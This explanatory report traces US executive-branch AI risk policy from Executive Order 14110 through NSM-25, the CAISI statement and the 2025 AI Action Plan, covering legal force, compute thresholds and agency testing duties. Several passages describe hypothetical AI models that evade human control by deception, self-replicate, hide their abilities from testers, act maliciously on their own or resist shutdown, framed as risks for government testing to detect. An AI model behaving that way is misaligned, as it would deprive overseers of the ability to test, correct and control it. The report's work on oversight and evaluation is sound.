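# US Federal AI Risk Priorities from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

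## What are these documents, and what force did each have?

Between October 2023 and July 2025, the US executive branch published four documents describing which dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerned it most. President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and a National Security Memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Under President Donald Trump, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025.

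All four documents concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and each contains a list of dangers. A priority domain is a kind of danger, such as biological weapons or hacking, that a government document names and assigns someone to test for or act on. The lists are similar, but the same phrase can have very different force in different documents, because one placed duties on companies under a federal statute and another is a press release.

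### The agencies

The Department of Commerce matters here mainly because of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards body. NIST writes voluntary guidance for companies, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for handling the risks of AI systems. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST in 2023, and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stayed there.

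The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It therefore has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is actually dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, largely through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The National Security Agency, the military's signals-intelligence service, has an AI Security Center whose work includes classified tests of how models could help hackers.

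### Biden's order and memorandum

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials and agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021), an order has the force of law only if it draws on powers that the Constitution grants to the president or that Congress has delegated. In practice, this makes agencies much easier to command than companies, because agencies already answer to the president, who generally needs a statute to require anything of a private firm.

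Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023. Most of its safety provisions are instructions to agencies with deadlines. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop a plan for its own evaluation tools. The order's definition of an agency excluded regulators that operate independently of the president, and Biden could only encourage them to take part.

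To impose duties on companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was the order's term for a large general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.2, which created the reporting duty, gave the government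 no power to hold back a release.

A national security memorandum is a written presidential directive on national security. Presidents have long issued such directives, and each administration tends to rename them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a legal opinion written for the White House, concludes that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order because that effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the form of the document. The practical difference is that a president need not publish a national security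 directive, and many are classified.

Biden published NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with a classified annex. He had promised it in section 4.8 of the 2023 order. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, counts it as the first national security memorandum on AI. It bound the 26 officials it was addressed to, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not companies. AISI had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The companies' reporting duty still rested on the 2023 order alone.

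Timing weakened NSM-25 from the start. Biden signed it with 88 days left in office, and the earliest of its deadlines for testing AI models was 120 days after signing, so they all fell due under his successor.

### How Trump undid them

Presidential directives stay in force after a president leaves office, until a court, Congress or a later president acts. A later president can normally revoke one with a signature, so policy made this way can change repeatedly over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell workers they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush restored the requirement, and Barack Obama revoked it again.

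Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 Biden-era actions. It lists the AI order as item (ggg) but doesn't discuss AI or give a reason specific to it. The revocation also removed the instruction behind the companies' reporting duty.

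NSM-25 was not on the list. Trump instead told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. A directive stands until a president acts on it, so NSM-25 formally remained in force throughout 2025, including when Lutnick made his announcement and the White House released its plan. Its practical force is harder to judge, because parts of it built on guidelines written under a since-rescinded order, and the officials it bound now worked for a president who had put it under review.

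Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It addressed the guidance and rules that agencies had already produced under Order 14110, which the revocation had left in place. Three presidential advisers were to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify whatever might obstruct a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, or propose doing so. The same advisers had 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving that policy.

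Later accounts sometimes confuse when Biden's Executive Order 14110 was revoked. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump credited Order 14179 with revoking Biden's policy, but Order 14179 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation came earlier.

### The two documents of 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is a press release. In it, Lutnick told industry, and in effect his own staff, what one office in his department, CAISI, would do from then on. It sets no deadlines, and CAISI's dealings with AI developers were to rest on "voluntary agreements". Lutnick or a successor can replace it with a different statement.

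The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in response to Order 14179, one day after the order's 180-day deadline. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The term "action plan" has no settled legal meaning. This one is a set of "Recommended Policy Actions", many with a lead agency but very few with a date. One exception, in AGORA's copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is that CAISI should host meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, concludes that the plan is not formally binding and requires nothing of agencies or companies. A later president can stop following it without revoking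 anything.

The AI Action Plan makes recommendations, but agency heads tend to heed the White House and can often act under powers they already have. For instance, the House Science Committee noted that the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, in line with one of the plan's recommendations. On the day the plan came out, Trump also issued commands through three executive orders, on ideological neutrality in the AI that agencies buy, exports of American AI and permits for data centres. He signed no separate order that day on testing frontier models for dangers, which the plan also covers.

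| Document | Issuer | Effect on agencies | Effect on companies | How a successor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Binding, mostly with deadlines | Developers of the largest models had to report to Commerce | A new presidential directive |
| NSM-25 | President Biden | Binding, mostly with deadlines | Voluntary testing | A new presidential directive |
| Commerce statement | Secretary Lutnick | Sets tasks for CAISI, without dates | Voluntary agreements | A new decision by the secretary |
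| AI Action Plan | White House | Recommendations, few dates | None directly | No formal step needed |

The sequence ends with two directives from June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit models with strong hacking abilities for government review before release, again voluntarily. Three days after that order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 more than sixteen months after he ordered the review. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

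| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 through Order 14148 and orders a review of Biden's national security memoranda |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179, which calls for an action plan |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan |
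| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 on a national policy framework for AI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25 |

### Reading a document's priorities

A government can easily name a danger, so a better sign of how seriously officials took it is whether they made a specific agency responsible, set a deadline, and gave that agency any power over companies unwilling to cooperate.

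Hacking remained a federal AI concern from 2023 to 2025, but companies' duty to report test results ended. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of any tests of whether their models could find and exploit software flaws. The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI gave the National Security Agency 120 days to build a classified testing capability, though companies could decline to take part. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) listed cybersecurity first among the examples of what the center would evaluate, but it set no deadline and did not require companies to take part. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

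Even a binding instruction with a deadline is only evidence of intent. An executive order cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has approved, and some orders fail. In January 2009 Obama ordered the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year, but the Congressional Research Service recorded in 2024 that it was still open.

An omission from these documents does not necessarily mean that the White House had dropped a priority. NSM-25 left nuclear risk off the list of dangers it assigned to Commerce because Energy was to lead on it, as the same sentence states. An official left off a directive's list of addressees may still have duties under it. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, who had been on Biden's list, but he also left out the director of the National Security Agency, and the memorandum gives that official work to do. The annex to NSM-25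 is classified, so it may contain priorities that the public cannot see.

The order in which these documents list risks does not rank them by probability. Executive Order 14110's 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model lists weapons of mass destruction before hacking. NSM-25, which the same president signed a year later, lists cybersecurity first and chemical weapons third among the risks for Commerce to test. Neither text gives a likelihood for any item, and the 2023 list is introduced with "such as", so its entries are examples.

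## Which AI dangers did the October 2023 executive order single out?

Executive Order 14110 covered many harms from AI, including fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. For the most powerful models, though, Biden singled out three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale hacking, and the evasion of human control. They appear in section 3(k), which defines a dual-use foundation model. Companies developing such models had to report to the Department of Commerce.

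### The definition

Under section 3(k), in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model meets five conditions:

- Its developers trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) without labels that people have added.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, another name for its weights.
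- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The conditions on data, self-supervision, size and range of uses describe large general models, whether or not they are dangerous. Only the condition on risky tasks concerns danger, and Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

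The order's example on CBRN weapons concerns non-experts, so a model that helped only experienced virologists would not fit it. The hacking example requires powerful operations against many kinds of target, so finding an occasional bug would not be enough. The example on evading human control mentions no attacker, and on the natural reading, the model itself does the deceiving. The first two examples involve misuse, where a person causes harm with an AI system, while a model that evades control could cause harm through its own behaviour.

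Biden introduced the three examples with "such as by", so a model could meet the definition without matching any of them. For example, a model that was extremely good at disrupting financial markets might pose a serious risk to "national economic security". The open wording let officials respond to dangers that nobody had foreseen in 2023, but it also meant that a company could not show that its model fell outside the definition just by ruling out the three examples.

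The definition depends on what a model is capable of rather than how the released product normally behaves, so a model meets it even if users receive it with technical protections meant to block its dangerous abilities. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the reasoning in its annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards can cost a few hundred, and a small amount of extra training can easily stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

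The problem is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Biden didn't restrict such releases, but in section 4.6 he gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and report back with recommendations.

Scharre also described all three dangers as "somewhat speculative" in November 2023. The best models of the time showed only early signs of the relevant abilities. Biden asked for information about models that companies had mostly not built yet.

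### From a definition to a duty

Section 4.2 required developers of models that met the definition to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about training, weight security and red-team results. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected training from sophisticated attackers, and what they had done to make the model safer. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose this information for future large models.

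The red-team reports were eventually supposed to follow NIST's guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, Biden set four topics, which overlap with the definition but don't match it exactly.

| Danger in the definition | Red-team results to report before NIST guidance |
|---|---|
| Non-experts designing, making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons | Lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons |
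| Powerful automated hacking | Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation | The possibility of self-replication or propagation |
| No direct counterpart | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |

The interim topics omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so biological weapons were the only kind on which companies had to send results immediately. The topic of self-replication only partly covers the danger of losing control. A model that copies itself to other computers would be harder to shut down, but a model can deceive its overseers without copying itself, and the interim topics don't mention deception. The order also doesn't define influencing "real or virtual events", a broad phrase that could plausibly cover both an AI agent that operates industrial machinery and one that posts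 on social media.

Section 4.2 required companies to disclose test results but not to run tests. The interim duty covered the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no results on it to report.

Section 4.1 was meant to fill part of that gap by building the government's own knowledge of testing. It required NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. It also required the Department of Energy to develop tools for judging whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. These tools had to handle AI systems somewhat more capable than those that existed at the time. Neither instruction mentions AI evading human control. The nearest thing is the order's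 general definition of red-teaming, which includes searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

Section 4.2(c) set out an additional measure against hacking. In it, Biden used separate emergency powers to have Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The interim test covered only models that were above a certain size and trained in a data centre above a certain capacity. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, pointed out that a foreign developer could therefore avoid being reported by training an equally large model more slowly in a smaller data centre.

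### What became of the reporting rule

Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent the questions on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline.

The bureau then tried to make the reporting permanent. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have worked as follows:

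1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above the compute threshold, or planned to within six months. The same applied to acquiring a very large computing cluster.
2. The bureau would send questions about training, security, red-team results and other safety matters.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more for any follow-up questions.
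4. A company whose activities had fallen below the threshold would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds, and that the rule would take respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. It promised to keep the answers confidential. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey, even though Biden had set a much lower threshold for them.

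Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation left in place the other authorities the bureau had cited, the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating powers under it. A later administration could therefore have tried to revive the reports without reinstating Biden's order.

### The compute thresholds

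It is hard to tell whether a model meets the definition in section 3(k) until it has been trained and tested. Biden therefore added a simpler measure that a company can estimate in advance, the number of computing operations used in training. The interim thresholds were 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe a common way to estimate the number. Multiply the connections in the network by two, then by three, then by the number of training examples and the number of passes through them. The two reflects the fact that each connection requires a multiplication and an addition. The three accounts for the whole learning step: the computer runs the data forward through the network, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the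 forward run. For a model that goes through its training data once, this gives a convenient rule of thumb:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or a letter of DNA. The calculations below use two imaginary models.

| | General model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion (5 × 10^11) | 5 billion (5 × 10^9) |
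| Training tokens | 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) | 4 trillion (4 × 10^12) |
| Estimated operations | 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Threshold | 10^26 | 10^23 |
| Above the threshold? | No | Yes |

The general model uses 750 times as much computation as the biological one, but only the biological model exceeds its threshold. Training the general model on 35 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would raise its total to 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is above its threshold.

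Biden also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Fist estimated that such a cluster would need about 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023 and, running at a typical 30% of its capacity, would take around 40 days to reach 10^26 operations. At the same rate, it would reach 10^23 in under an hour.

The lower threshold is good evidence that Biden's officials gave biological weapons special priority, since biology is the only field with its own threshold. Fist thought this made sense because specialised biological models offered "a pretty clear way" for someone to do a lot of harm in the near term. Fist's example was an AI system for finding medicines, which a user could run in reverse. A colleague, Bill Drexel, described biosecurity as perhaps the first area where AI could dramatically change the risk of a major catastrophe.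 He cited July 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that AI tools could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two to three years.

Specialised models can be powerful in their own field while using far less computation than a general chatbot, so a single threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have missed them. The gap between the two thresholds therefore does not mean that officials considered biological models a thousand times more dangerous. The lower threshold did not cover general models that could help with biological weapons but had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

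The biological threshold also doesn't quite match the definition in section 3(k). The hypothetical biological model above has 5 billion parameters, fewer than the "tens of billions" in the definition, and a model of DNA may not be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Section 4.2 nevertheless covered "any model" above the interim threshold. Biden seems to have wanted these models covered whether or not they fit the definition.

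Administration officials said they had set the general threshold at 10^26 operations to exclude existing models, according to Scharre, who cited leaked information that OpenAI's GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre expected developers to reach the threshold soon because the computation used to train large models was doubling roughly every 10 months, a pace at which a fivefold increase takes just under two years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. The usual worry was therefore that the threshold would soon cover too many models, and Biden told the Commerce Department to update it regularly.

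By late 2026 there was reason to worry about the opposite problem, that the threshold would miss highly capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that had set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid improvements in algorithms. The figure apparently includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to a clarification relayed by the LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would also have counted this later training, but doing so would not have brought these models over the threshold.

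The word "most" allows for exceptions. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was arguing against a proposed safety threshold of 10^25, which he said could burden smaller developers. That threshold would also cover some models that Biden's would miss.

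If left unchanged, the 2023 interim threshold would therefore not have covered many of the capable models released in 2026. The definition in section 3(k) has stayed more relevant because it depends on what a model can do, but it is much harder to apply before anyone has tested the model.

### The order's wider concerns

Biden's order lists many more harms than the three examples in section 3(k). It opens by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. Section 2 sets out eight principles for agencies, covering safety, innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership.

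| Concern | What Biden committed agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Enforce existing consumer protection law and add appropriate safeguards |
| Discrimination | Hold those who develop and use AI to standards against unlawful discrimination |
| Disinformation and fake content | Commerce to report within 240 days on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content |
| Jobs | Adapt training for workers and oppose workplace uses that undermine rights or job quality |
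| Critical infrastructure | Assess the risks within 90 days and then every year; write safety guidelines within 180 days |

These concerns were also important in the order. According to section 2, AI had already worsened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, whereas Scharre could still call the dangers in section 3(k) speculative. The legal duty on AI developers set the three dangers apart. Section 4.2 did not require OpenAI or Google to report how many jobs a model might displace, or how often it helped with fraud. Discrimination could perhaps have entered their reports later, because the order's definition of red-teaming includes tests for "discriminatory outputs", but that depended on what NIST put in its guidelines.

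The order lists critical infrastructure with biotechnology and cybersecurity among the "most pressing security risks", in a passage that does not mention evasion of human control. Biden also went further towards regulating critical infrastructure than he did with AI developers. Once the Department of Homeland Security had finished its safety guidelines, the White House had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of them mandatory. Those rules would have applied to the owners and operators of systems such as power grids, not to the companies building the models. Section 4.4 set up a separate programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with a particular focus on biological weapons.

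### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The main objection to the reporting duty was to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War, and critics thought Biden was using a wartime supply law to regulate a new industry without asking Congress. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Republican Senator Mike Rounds told Politico (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion piece in The Hill, made the same case, describing the act as a tool for avoiding shortages in wars and emergencies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House oversight committee was divided in March 2024 over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. It noted that Biden had already used the act for vaccines, baby formula and renewable energy.

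The administration replied that AI posed a national security threat serious enough to justify using the act. It also had a narrower legal argument. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that Biden relied on the authority to gather information in Title VII rather than the much stronger power in Title I to compel companies. The bureau's proposed rule quotes the Title VII passage, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. That passage does not mention an emergency, so Rounds's point is weaker against a demand for reports than against an order to build or supply something.

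The critics have a stronger case about the act's purpose. To fit the reports into a law about industrial capacity, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and satellites were coming to depend on AI, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and secure. That reasonably justifies a survey, but it isn't really why Biden wanted the red-team results. The bureau justified asking about weapons and hacking tests by arguing that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use these models, and it put self-replication tests in the same category. This argument works well for misuse by a foreign government or terrorist group, but less well for a model that causes harm through its own behaviour. For that danger, the bureau's best argument was that unpredictable AI could cause fatal accidents in military equipment. Quarterly reports with no end date also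 look more like ongoing regulation than an industry study.

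## What did the October 2024 National Security Memorandum add?

In NSM-25, Biden told agencies how to divide up the work of testing companies' AI models. He demanded nothing new of the companies, whereas the dispute over the Defense Production Act was about what he could demand of them. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies. Those on testing for dangerous capabilities are in section 3.3 of the memorandum.

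The memorandum, NSM-25, also changed which AI models were covered. Under Executive Order 14110, companies' duties depended on how much computation they had used in training, pending criteria from the Commerce Department. NSM-25 instead defines a frontier model by its performance, as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge", according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. A very capable model trained with little computation would therefore qualify. Specialised biological models, which had their own threshold in the 2023 order, generally would not, because they aren't general-purpose.

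### AISI's role

In NSM-25, Biden made AISI the government's "primary" point of contact for developers on voluntary testing, both before and after a model's release. CSIS quotes a senior Biden administration official calling the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute. AISI had already started this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Before NSM-25, a commerce secretary could have let those agreements lapse without contradicting the president, but the memorandum instructed Commerce to build "an enduring capability" for such tests.

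Under section 3.3, a test would have worked roughly like this:

1. A developer volunteers a model before releasing it.
2. AISI runs unclassified tests, and other agencies may run classified ones in their own fields.
3. Those agencies send AISI their results within 30 days of finishing.
4. AISI tells the developer and the president's national security adviser about any risks it has found and how to reduce them.
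5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and with what protections.

Under Section 3.3, if AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but the section gave it no power to delay a release. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reported that the technology trade group ITI praised AISI's prominent role.

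### The four capabilities

AISI's general remit covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", the risk that a model acts harmfully by itself. For its first assignment, it had 180 days to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It was to find out whether the models could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons
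- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

AISI could add other risks that it identified.

The weapons item is broader than its counterpart in the 2023 order, which was about helping non-experts. A model that saved a trained virologist six months of work would count as accelerating a weapon's development, even if it were useless to a beginner. The hacking item is also broader, because the order's example required powerful attacks on a wide range of targets, while a model could "aid" a cyber operation just by writing a convincing phishing email. Nearly any good model would do that to some degree, and NSM-25 doesn't specify how much help is too much, so AISI would have had to decide.

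The last two items come closest to the order's "evasion of human control". This is hard to test for, because a model that was good at deceiving its overseers might also deceive its testers. If the testers found nothing, they couldn't be sure whether the model was harmless or had hidden its abilities.

Testers can observe whether a model carries out malicious behaviour or builds other models. For example, a tester could put a model on a sealed-off network, tell it to steal a file, and record how far it gets without human help. To test the fourth capability, building other models, the tester could give the model some computing power and a small open model, and see whether it can train the small model to find software flaws and then deploy it. A model that could do this would be worrying even if its developer had protected it well, because those protections might not carry over to the models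 it made.

In an annotated copy of the memorandum from CNAS (2024), Caleb Withers wrote that current models struggled to stay "on track" towards a goal over long periods. He thought progress on this could be transformative for autonomous hacking and for experiments related to weapons of mass destruction. Biden also asked AISI for ways to measure general abilities, such as reasoning and writing code. This was useful because such measurements might give early warning of several dangers at once.

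However, the two autonomy items leave out much of what people fear about losing control of AI. Neither mentions deception. They also cover what a model can do but not what it tends to do. A model might be able to break into a network when told to but never try it unprompted, while a less capable one might resist shutdown. Self-replication, one of the order's interim topics for red-team reports, is at best partly covered, since a model that copies itself hasn't clearly developed an "other" model.

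The list also leaves out accidents, although Biden acknowledged in section 1 that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent". For example, a model that wiped a hospital's records while trying to tidy them up would not be behaving maliciously. AISI could have tested for any of this under its power to add risks, but the list did not require it to. Biden told eight agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, which could include interpretability (the study of how models work internally), but he set no deadline.

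### Who had to test what

Biden divided AI testing largely by whether it was classified. AISI led unclassified testing, while the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy were to build classified tests for hacking and for nuclear and radiological risks. Withers argued that unclassified tests weren't enough because they have obvious limits for a subject like nuclear proliferation, and because governments hold specialised data that could make a model much more capable in these fields.

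| Agency | Task in section 3.3 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of how models could aid hacking | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, both classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
| AISI | Pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| AISI | Issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks | 22 April 2025 |
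| AISI | Develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Write a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy | Set up a pilot project able to support those tests | 21 July 2025 |
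| AISI and Energy | Each send the president a first annual report on its evaluations | 21 July 2025 |
| White House science, security and pandemic offices | Develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | 17 April 2026 |

The memorandum directed the Department of Energy to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected data). Testing fine-tuned models addressed Scharre's earlier concern about cheap modifications.

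Classified testing for biological and chemical risks was further behind than testing for hacking. NSA had 120 days to build working tests for hacking, while the agencies responsible for biological and chemical risks had 210 days just to write a plan. One reason for caution is that such tests could be mistaken for an attempt to develop weapons, so the plan had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

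Several of the tasks were also weakly worded. AISI only had to "pursue" tests, and the Department of Energy only had to "seek" to develop its capability, so either could have complied by making a serious attempt and failing.

### Civil rights, harassment and impersonation

Section 3.3 also covered the 2023 order's wider concerns. AISI's voluntary tests were to address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including those related to privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and the safety of individuals and groups. Its guidance for developers had to explain how to deal with "societal risks", such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

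These concerns had a lower status than the four capabilities. AISI could have completed its first two tests without checking either model for discrimination, because the instructions for those tests were about threats to national security. AISI had to write guidance on harassment and impersonation, but developers didn't have to follow it. Geoffrey Gertz, also writing for CNAS, welcomed the attention to privacy but thought the tests would work better if Congress first passed a comprehensive privacy law to build on.

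A separate framework, published the same day, governed national security agencies' own use of AI. It banned some uses, including removing humans from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, and required safeguards for other "high-impact" uses. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that agencies were still "left to police themselves", according to Parrish and colleagues.

In January 2025, Shaw predicted that the parts on bias and discrimination would be removed first, but thought most of the safety testing provisions might remain because they were voluntary for companies and focused on national security.

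### What agencies did before it ended

Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned in October 2024 that meeting any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton".

The clearest result of NSM-25 was a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which AISI set up on 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from the Departments of Defense (including NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together. The announcement lists nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.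 It doesn't mention system autonomy, though the list ends with "and more".

NIST updated its TRAINS announcement in May 2026 to say that the group had continued to expand under CAISI, the renamed AISI, and had participants from more than 10 agencies. This is good evidence that the cooperation Biden ordered continued under Trump, at least in this form.

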